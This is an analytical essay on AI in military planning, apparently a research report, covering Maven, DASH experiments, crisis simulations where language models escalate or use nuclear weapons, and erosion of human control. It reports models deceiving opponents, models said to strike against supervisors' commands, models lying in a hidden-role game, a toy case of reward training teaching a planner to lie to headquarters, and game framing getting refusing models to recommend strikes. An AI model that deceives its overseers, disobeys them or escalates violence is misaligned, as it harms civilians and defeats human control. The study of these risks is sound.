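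Maven Smart System is much further along. Project Maven began in 2017 as a way to find objects in drone video, and the platform now gives everyone from forward units to the president a shared view of the war. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that it had more than 50,000 users, compared with the 20,000 active users reported for 2025. The Pentagon is making it a programme of record, a permanent programme with its own budget. The European command has rebuilt its main operational display around Maven. Park and colleagues cite a press report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, helps Maven's users analyse intelligence and prioritise potential targets. Stanley describes the human role as exercising judgment, which the tools "amplify".

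These systems also combine logistics with battle planning. Stanley's office has opened two-way data sharing with GATES, which tracks air cargo and passengers. The office is also funding work on a tool that the Indo-Pacific command is meant to use to weigh supplies and risk. If such links work, a commander choosing between the road and the ridges could see at once whether the ammunition for the third plan would arrive.

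The Pentagon announced a newer project, Agent Network, on June 25, 2026. It is one of seven projects under the Pentagon's January AI strategy, and its partners are the Indo-Pacific, European and Southern commands. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and that one early use is "predictive targeting".

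The Department of War says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But agents that search continuously also determine which options commanders see, and commanders cannot choose options they are never shown. The department promises rigorous testing during development and fielding, but it gave no results at the launch. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

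### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published comparisons of machine and human planning from a series of experiments called DASH. Ohlund's team ran three of the experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the 805th Combat Training Squadron. Six companies and a military software team each built tools for the second and third.

In DASH 2, held in the summer, crews had to choose a weapon for a known target. Developers watched crews work without AI and had two weeks to build tools to help them. The organizers then compared crews using the tools with crews working alone. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that the machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human teams, with similar accuracy. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show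 Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force recalled different figures: ten options in about eight seconds, compared with three options in 16 minutes for people. That is only about three times as many options but roughly 400 times as many per second, and such ratios depend heavily on when the timing ends.

Some of the machines' options were not viable. The general described, for example, software that chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. An experienced officer would probably catch this, but two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, an officer would need about 50 minutes to read the 300 or so for a single problem. Henley also reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70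 per cent to more than 90. It is encouraging that engineers could fix most of the failures at once. However, this also means that one flaw had made more than a fifth of the recommendations invalid, whereas different officers tend to make different mistakes.

In the autumn, DASH 3 tested whole courses of action and produced the better-known result. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour for problems such as planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft after their own base was attacked, and protecting a Navy ship that had broken down and was drifting. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 per cent.

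The gap is large, but it compares the best of several tools with human plans overall. If seven tools were equally good, each producing valid plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges graded 30 plans from each, the highest scorer would typically reach about 90 per cent by luck alone. Luck probably can't explain a lead of 49 percentage points over people, but it could have inflated the best tool's score. The Air Force's account doesn't give the other tools' scores or the number of plans graded.

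Ohlund gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. Most knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of guidance and data on weapons, which the human planners often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and adapted the spreadsheets and text for its software. The comparison of 19 minutes with less than one presumably excludes the time spent on that work.

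The organizers added weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully represent it. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, although Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the machines' outputs "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can execute.

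DASH 3 is still reasonable evidence that software can beat hurried people at absorbing unfamiliar documents and producing workable options. But a viable plan can still lose, and the published scores do not measure how the plans would have fared against a thinking enemy. A better test would use staffs who know the problem, give half of them the software, and let an opposing team try to defeat both sets of plans. The judges would not know which plans had machine help, a precaution CADET's designers took more than twenty years ago. SIGNAL Media reported that the Air Force intended to hold three more experiments starting in May 2026.

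### Does war give AI what it needs?

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubts that AI's success in business will carry over to battle. He divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, and sees current AI as a way to make prediction easier. Deciding whether to take an umbrella, for example, requires a prediction about rain and a judgment about how much you mind getting wet. As prediction gets easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable, and companies have built institutions that supply both. Companies share technical standards, can usually enforce their contracts, and see millions of similar transactions.

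These things are hard to get in war. Lindsay reviews eight conditions under which machine learning works well, taken from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of past examples, clear feedback on clear goals, and a problem that does not change quickly. But wars are rare and each has unusual features. Leaders disagree about what they are fighting for, and opponents try to change whatever the other side has learned to expect. He adds that if AI makes war faster, AI undermines the stability it needs to work well. The convoy program fails because the enemy has an incentive to make the program's training data misleading.

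He also draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 Parnas argued that nobody could build trustworthy software to manage that battle. Its designers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked. Nobody could test the software realistically before a real attack. Engineers normally make military software reliable by repairing it in the field. Parnas recalled that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter and that trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

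AI has changed a good deal since both men wrote. Parnas was discussing programs built from explicit rules, and Lindsay was writing when ChatGPT was new. One of Lindsay's eight conditions is that a task should not require long reasoning from common sense and broad background knowledge. That condition matters less now because language models can read an order written in prose and infer tasks that it doesn't state. DASH 3 is also some evidence against his view, because its tools handled unfamiliar problems with about 20 pages of briefing. But people had put the data in order for the best of those tools, and Lindsay argues that AI depends on this kind of human work.

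Unlike a real war, a war game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play it thousands of times. In 2017, a program from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation beat human players seven games to one at a national wargaming contest. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese military's Joint Operations College described a virtual commander that takes the senior role in computer war games. Whether skill at a war game carries over to a real war depends on how well the game's designers guessed what the enemy would do. Parnas made the same complaint about the missile shield.

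The war with Iran tested Parnas's argument in conditions he did not have in mind. It lasted weeks, so engineers could repair and extend the software during the war. Transcom's staff built prototypes in a day, and Stanley says that when the command running the war requested commercial data, his teams supplied it in less than 24 hours. Maven's users could also discard a bad recommendation if they noticed it. Parnas thought a missile defence would lack both field repair and human correction. These remedies would be much scarcer on the first day of a war with a stronger opponent who had kept its best methods secret and begun by cutting communications.

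Stanley believes the war settled the matter. "The question now is not whether it works," he told the subcommittee, but how to extend it to three million people. As evidence, he says that Maven and the department's data platform enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and shortened targeting "from days into seconds". Elsewhere in the same statement, he says the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. The two times may describe different tasks, but these figures don't show how many of the targets were the right ones, or whether hitting them brought Iran closer to accepting American terms. Lindsay observes that armed forces with unclear goals tend to measure their own performance, and a count of targets is such a measure.

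Maven's growing number of users and the continued use of Transcom's prototypes suggest that staffs find the software convenient, but not that their plans are better. Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, which makes outside reporting less useful as evidence.

Stanley's partial answer on data is that the Pentagon has operational data and live environments for testing that no company can match. His office is also building a simulator, Ender's Foundry, that uses data from live exercises to develop new tactics. This will help with repetition, but records from the Iran war describe only one opponent and cannot show what would have happened under a different plan. Feedback is also uneven. A staff can learn within hours whether a missile hit a building but may wait months to learn whether hitting it was wise, and by then many other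 causes will have affected the outcome. Software trained on such records will probably improve fastest at tasks whose results are easiest to measure, such as hitting targets.

Lindsay expects AI to do best in logistics and administration, where war most resembles civilian life. If he is right that it cannot cope with a resourceful enemy, it would probably also struggle to outwit its own operators, which makes loss of control less of a worry. But a commander who trusts such software could still lose a battalion or widen a war because of its errors. Lindsay also expects opponents of automated forces to avoid the fight the software has prepared for, by attacking new kinds of targets or taking the war elsewhere. In the first days of the Iran war, according to Stanley, Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

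## How language models behave in simulated crises

The DASH 3 judges graded whether a plan was workable, not whether carrying it out would widen the war. Since 2024, researchers have studied that second question by having language models play or advise a government in simulated crises. They record how often the models choose force.

### How a simulation works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which eight copies of the same language model play eight countries. Each country is named after a colour and has a short history that loosely resembles a real state's. Some countries want to change the world order and others want to keep it. The game lasts 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, all eight copies move at once. Each writes some private reasoning, then chooses up to three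 actions, not counting messages, from a menu of 27 that ranges from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Another language model then describes the consequences, and its description is added to the next day's instructions.

To compare runs, the researchers gave each de-escalating action a score of −2, neutral ones 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. They did not show the models these scores. A country that opens peace talks, makes one show of strength and commits one act of non-violent escalation on the same day scores −2 + 4 + 12 = 14. The day's escalation score is the average over the eight countries, so one nuclear attack adds 60 ÷ 8 = 7.5 points.

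A language model's output is partly random, so the same simulated crisis can end differently each time. Rivera and colleagues therefore ran ten simulations for each of five models in each of three scenarios (a quiet start, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150.

### The results of 2024

The table gives the results from the quiet start. The last two columns are shares of all the actions a model took.

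| Model | Average escalation score | Violent actions | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 2.00% | 0.21% |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 2.58% | 0.20% |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 5.65% | 7.08% |

No model reduced tensions to a statistically significant degree in any scenario. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern they could have used to predict these jumps. All the models built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed, which would have made their countries more stable.

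The columns for violent and nuclear actions are more informative than the average score, which can mislead. GPT-4 scored more than twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, although in this scenario GPT-4 used no violence and Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took more actions, roughly 760 per simulation compared with about 250. The scale also counts five acts of non-violent escalation as much as one nuclear attack, a weighting few governments would accept.

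Unlike the other models, GPT-4-Base lacks the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. About one in 14 of GPT-4-Base's actions was nuclear, and it once explained an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Evidently a model's behaviour in a crisis depends a great deal on what its developers do after the initial training.

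Such figures are hard to judge without knowing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. On the first of two moves, teams recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. On the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia. Each model simulated whole teams and played 80 games in each version of the experiment.

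The models and the experts had a lot in common, though the newer models were less similar to the experts. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Both the experts and the models often turned aggressive after opening with de-escalation. The chance of this happening on the second move was 65 per cent for human teams, give or take about 15 points, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 for GPT-3.5 and 86 for GPT-4o.

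Changing the instructions had some odd effects. In some games the president set three priorities: to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding these priorities made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels more often. But describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices. The models also became more aggressive if they first wrote out the team's discussion. The simulated players hardly ever disagreed in these discussions, even when the instructions stressed that they had to argue their way to an agreement. Such a model would therefore have given a commander few dissenting views.

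### Better instructions

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the quiet start from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried new instructions and also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. They ran each version ten times.

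| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks. The ten original runs had included about six, possibly all from one or two wars. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results are good evidence that a user can steer a model with a sentence or two, at no cost and without technical training.

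However, the crisis worsened over the 14 days in every version Elbaum and Panter tracked. They also acknowledge that the study didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that conceded everything would have scored very well. A staff planning an offensive is unlikely to ask its software to consider de-escalation, and if one sentence can halve a score, another can presumably raise it. Lowering the temperature makes the model give its most likely answer more consistently, which helps only if that answer is restrained.

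An escalation score also doesn't measure which targets a model chooses. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined the targets chosen by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulations set in three regions of the world. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, and all three models broke this rule, at rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90, so an army's choice of model affects its legal risk. The models became more tolerant of civilian casualties as the crisis went on, and Drinkall's measure of expected harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

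Drinkall used the models as sold and does not claim to predict how a system adapted for military use would behave. Different instructions might change these figures considerably, given how much Elbaum and Panter changed with one sentence. The rise over time is more worrying, because a staff that tested a model only on the first day of a crisis would miss it.

### A nuclear crisis with a winner

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.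 The action did not have to match the announcement.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Most nuclear use was tactical, against military targets. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, and Payne attributes both cases to a rule that sometimes replaces a player's move with a more violent one, although he writes in some footnotes that the model chose it. The models could also choose from eight kinds of concession, but none did. Nuclear threats and attacks made the other side back down only 25 per cent of the time.

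Some of Payne's scenarios set a deadline and others did not. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of those games and lost every time it faced another model. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. A laboratory that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have called it safe.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the deadline itself, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the player was told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of the rest of the scenario.

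The rules also reward escalation. The side that acts more forcefully gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A threat to destroy cities counts for much less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. The number of deaths doesn't affect the final result. A player who wants to win therefore has good reasons to use nuclear weapons and almost none to make a concession. People might have acted as the models did, but none played the game for comparison.

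Payne describes the models' deception as spontaneous. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. Once it reached the lower nuclear steps, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents failed to adjust. The deception was skilful, but the game's design suggested the idea, because the models had to give a public intention and a private action separately on every turn.

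### One question at a time

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used separate prompts instead of a long game and collected far more answers. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times per model, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

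Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. Part of the gap between these results and Payne's comes from counting answers rather than games. Payne's games had about 16 turns and two players, so each gave roughly 31 chances to use a nuclear weapon. If models took each chance 2 per cent of the time, independently, about 47 per cent of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap probably comes from Payne's rules and scenarios, and from each side's escalation provoking the other's.

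The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers who put the same question to the same system could therefore get very different advice. The country being advised affected the answers more than wording that raised the stakes. Nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the nuclear share in three of the eight models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

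### What simulations leave out

A model may treat a simulation as fiction, where violence has no real consequences. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, though country names like Red and Purple may have revealed that the scenario was invented. Lamparth and colleagues stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only role-playing, and found no significant change. The framing mattered more in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which presents a final decision after nine fixed rounds of escalation. Several of the nine models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Results from games may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend a real strike. They also suggest that anyone who wants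 such a recommendation can get one by describing the decision as part of a game.

The options offered to the models also affect the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. In the arms control scenarios, where the original choice was to cooperate or not, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers and proposed cooperating on conditions. Most of the new proposals resembled an option already on the list, so the original options had not badly distorted the results. But much of diplomacy consists of negotiating conditions, and leaving them out of the options makes any player look more stubborn.

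Payne's and Rivera's models also acted as heads of state, making decisions for a whole country that nobody could overrule. The systems that armed forces are buying advise staff on narrower questions, such as which of two roads a convoy should take, and an officer can reject the answer. None of these experiments asked a model for a transport schedule. For logistics, it would be more useful if researchers had a model plan the protection of a fuel depot during a crisis, then asked experts playing the other side whether the resulting movements looked like preparations for an attack. This could reveal a danger that researchers would miss by having models choose from a menu of actions that includes a nuclear strike.

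### Does war planning teach dangerous abilities?

The convoy example suggested that military planning rewards skill at deception. A planner also has to work out what a rival believes and secure fuel, trucks and ammunition before they run out. These abilities would be dangerous in a system that had turned against its users. The models in the simulations already showed all of them. Those in Payne's study forecast their opponents' moves and misled them, and those in Rivera's accumulated weapons. But these were general-purpose models, so most of their skill must have come from something other than military work. Payne thinks it probably came from the human writing that developers train them on, which includes books on strategy.

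A planning system that is excellent at deceiving an enemy may still be completely honest with its own headquarters. Loss of control would also require a disposition to deceive its own side. The ability makes such a disposition more dangerous, because a system that deceives poorly is more likely to be caught.

In Payne's games, the models deceived rivals, as the rules allowed, so the results are evidence of ability rather than disposition. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, provides a little evidence about disposition. It describes simulations in which models deceived without instruction and launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands, and it reports that stronger reasoning did not prevent this. If the account is accurate, models sometimes disobey their supervisors in simulated wars. However, the account is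 second-hand, and it does not show that training for war caused the disobedience.

Training could turn an ability to deceive into a disposition to deceive if it rewards results without checking how the system obtained them. Suppose developers train a planner on the convoy problem and reward it for every tonne that arrives. Choosing a road at random delivers 60 tonnes on average, and sending empty trucks as a decoy delivers 100. The simulated headquarters lends trucks for decoys only half the time, but it always lends them to carry the wounded. A planner that honestly asks for decoy trucks delivers 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80 tonnes on average, while one that lies to headquarters and says the trucks are for the wounded delivers 100 and so earns a higher reward.

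The developers could subtract a penalty for false requests, but only for those they catch. If they catch a quarter of false requests, the penalty must exceed 80 tonnes for honest requests to get a higher average reward. They could also leave the headquarters out of the simulation, so the planner would get no practice at deceiving it. The danger therefore depends less on the military subject than on what the developers reward and how well they check the requests.

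A parcel company could make the same mistake by rewarding its scheduling agent only for punctuality. If the agent gets more vans by exaggerating how urgent its deliveries are, it will learn to exaggerate. The strongest reply to the claim about abilities is that civilian training on long tasks and competitive games builds much the same skills. An agent that spends days on a software project has to obtain computing time and access. Poker rewards bluffing, and by 2022 researchers had trained a program to play the board game Diplomacy, which requires cooperation and deceit, about as well as people do.

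Language models will lie to win a game, even without military training. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, adapted a party game in which players conceal which team they belong to. They gave each model the record of a game in progress, in which it was secretly the leader of the fascist team and the other players were demanding to know its side. Telling the truth would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers also tested six models with the teams renamed after snails and slugs, and all six still lied. But some models played only twice, and concealment is part of this kind of game, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would lie to an employer.

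In the comparison with a world without military use, this raises *R*₀ and reduces what military planning adds. But war rewards deception more than most business does. A parcel company gains little from misleading its customers and may be sued for it, whereas a battle planner can be rewarded for deceiving someone in almost every exercise. That extra practice could make a system better at deception than commercial work would. Whether it would also make the system more inclined to deceive its users is an empirical question.

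None of the crisis studies trained a model on military material and then examined its behaviour in other work, so they offer no direct evidence on whether such training affects that behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues argue that further training on classified military data would shift a model's strategic preferences without guaranteeing any particular behaviour, but they did not test this. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base shows that later training can change behaviour a great deal, but that training made the model more restrained, and the researchers measured the change inside a war game.

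In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could train one copy of a model on war planning, train a second on commercial logistics of similar length and difficulty, and leave a third alone. They would then give all three the same civilian jobs, including some that would go better if the model misled its user, and count the lies. Researchers could run a smaller version with Defense Llama, a model Drinkall lists, which Scale AI made by training Meta's Llama 3 further for military planning. Those with access to it could compare it with the original. The military model might even lie less, because armies write a great deal about following lawful orders and reporting accurately to headquarters, as well as about deceiving the enemy.

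## Whether people will still decide

In a real headquarters, unlike in the crisis games, a person approves the plan. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, promised in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Cooper was talking about formal authority, which means that a plan has no force until a person approves it. Effective control also requires that the person be able to understand the plan, reject it and replace it. The airlift plan, for example, used up most of the fuel reserved for evacuating the wounded. An officer who signs it believing that the tanks at home are full has only formal authority. Another officer might notice the problem ten minutes before the first aircraft leaves, when nobody on her staff can still build a schedule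 by hand. She understands the plan but can't replace it, so she will probably sign too.

One way to measure people's effective control is by the share of serious errors they stop in the plans that reach them. Regulations show who has formal authority, but this share can be measured only when plans contain errors. Airports deal with the same problem by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images that baggage screeners watch. A headquarters could plant errors in its software's plans during exercises and count how many the staff caught.

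Regulations are often vague about what human involvement they require. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that several Western armed forces require "appropriate" or "context-dependent" human involvement, which stresses judgment over strict control of every action. Commanders remain accountable even when nobody explicitly decided on a strike. This gives them a good reason to check, but they may still lack the time or information to do so.

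### How control could erode

Denise Garcia, a political scientist, makes most of the argument that people will lose effective control without anyone choosing to give it up. She writes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Garcia 2026) that AI lets armed forces process information and respond faster, and their rivals then speed up to avoid falling behind. Commanders have less time to review each plan, so they may rely on the software's recommendation instead of waiting for a detailed analysis. The change is then hard to reverse, because staff who no longer plan unaided forget how to do it, and new staff never learn.

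Planning software can strengthen or weaken human control, depending largely on how fast the enemy acts. Suppose a staff takes six hours to draft a plan and two to review it, and the enemy also needs eight hours. If software cuts the drafting to a minute and the enemy stays slow, the staff can spend almost eight hours on review, about four times as long as before. If the enemy buys similar software and acts within an hour, the staff has at most 59 minutes for review, less than half as long as before.

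There is good evidence that planning is getting faster. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images, said that during an exercise one targeting cell took minutes instead of hours to go from detecting a target to engaging it. In Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley describes commanders identifying a target and selecting a way to attack it by clicking on a screen. But neither account shows that an enemy made this speed necessary, and armed forces can also lose review time because they like being fast.

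The loss of skill is plausible, but there is less evidence for it. The people who used to compile Transcom's daily summary by hand presumably learned which late flights mattered and which reports to distrust. Their successors, who will only read the software's version, may become better at other things but will be less likely to notice when the summary is wrong.

### The battlefield singularity

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described a possible "battlefield singularity" in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. This is a tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond, leaving them completely out of the loop. A narrow version has existed since the 1980s in the automatic modes that warships and air defence batteries use to shoot down missiles that arrive too quickly for their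 crews to respond. Scharre imagines this spreading until thousands of drones on each side find targets and react to one another along an entire front. Like coaches on the sidelines, people could change the general instructions but couldn't intervene in time to affect a particular move.

Scharre compares this to stock markets, where trading programs react within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes", sudden collapses in prices. Exchanges now use circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too sharply. No similar authority could suspend a war between two armies, so Scharre worries about a "flash war" that escalates before anyone can stop it. An army that slowed down on its own might lose. Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, has asked how the United States would respond to competitors whose machines made bad decisions faster.

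Scharre expects this to take several decades. He thinks armies are often conservative, and that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first. His estimate therefore depends partly on institutions, so rapid progress in AI models would not necessarily shorten it much. It is also more about fighting than planning. Physical warfare has to wait for supplies to arrive, however quickly software can reroute them, and this is one reason he expects cyberwarfare to adopt AI fastest.

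A headquarters could lose effective control much earlier, even without swarms, if its reviewers know too little or have too little time. Rodriguez cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Protocol required him to pass the warning to his superiors, but he correctly judged it false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Petrov had little formal authority over the Soviet response, but he understood what an attack would look like and was willing to reject the system's warning.

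Petrov could at least check the warning against common sense. Scharre describes another Soviet system, VRYAN, that was meant to predict a surprise attack from signs such as the amount of blood in American blood banks. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they sent, so the agents sent worthless reports. Nobody could test the forecasts against earlier surprise attacks by the United States, because there had been none. Parnas saw a similar difficulty in testing a missile shield. Modern AI could make the problem worse. Scharre warns that if a system gives a 70 per cent chance of attack and explains why, the explanation may not reflect how it reached the number.

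How software presents options also affects what people understand. Wood and colleagues point out that decision support can undermine judgment through framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. People may approve a convoy when they read that "ninety trucks in a hundred will arrive" but reject it when they read that "ten crews in a hundred will be lost."

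### Seventy-two seconds

Published figures about Maven offer a way to estimate how short review might become. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied exercises in which the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to find and choose targets. About 20 people matched the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco also reports that Army leaders hope firing units will be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

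If 20 reviewers shared 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would handle 50, leaving 3,600 ÷ 50 = 72 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from separate statements, one about what a team had done and the other about what the Army would like to do, so combining them is only an illustration. It also assumes that all 20 do nothing except review, and they would have less time per recommendation if they had other duties. In 72 seconds, a reviewer could reject a target that is obviously a hospital, but could hardly find out whether a building that was a barracks last month is now a shelter.

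Later accounts present the figure more as an achievement. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports a claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Generating that many recommendations is much easier than making 1,000 good decisions. Tom's Hardware also repeats a report that Maven helped process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Stanley told Breaking Defense that American forces took 38 days to strike the campaign's 13,000 targets. The table shows how long 20 reviewers, working around the clock, would have for each item at these rates.

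| Pace | Items an hour | Time for each |
|---|---|---|
| The Army's hope | 1,000 | 72 seconds |
| First day of the Iran war | 42 | 29 minutes |
| Whole campaign | 14 | 84 minutes |

The war's actual pace was therefore much slower than the hoped-for one. The command presumably had more than 20 people reviewing targets, and staffs may have studied many of the first day's targets long before the war. But the campaign figure counts only targets American forces struck. If reviewers considered ten candidates for each target struck, the 84 minutes per target would fall to about eight per candidate.

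Software can also sort the recommendations so that people see only the best. If 20 reviewers split the top 100 of 1,000 recommendations each hour, they have 12 minutes for each, but the software dismisses the other 900 without human review. A wrongly dismissed item may be a missed opportunity in targeting, but in logistics it may be a unit's request for ammunition, and the people who approve the remaining 100 requests won't know the unit asked.

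### Do people check?

More time to decide helps only if people use it to check the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that this kind of over-reliance is a bigger danger than the technology itself.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They were members of the public, not officials or officers. After five practice rounds, each participant judged whether ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers described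 the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They decided at random whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 per cent chance of changing their answer. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But many participants had good reason to take advice, because they got barely more than half of the practice rounds right, about what they would have scored by guessing.

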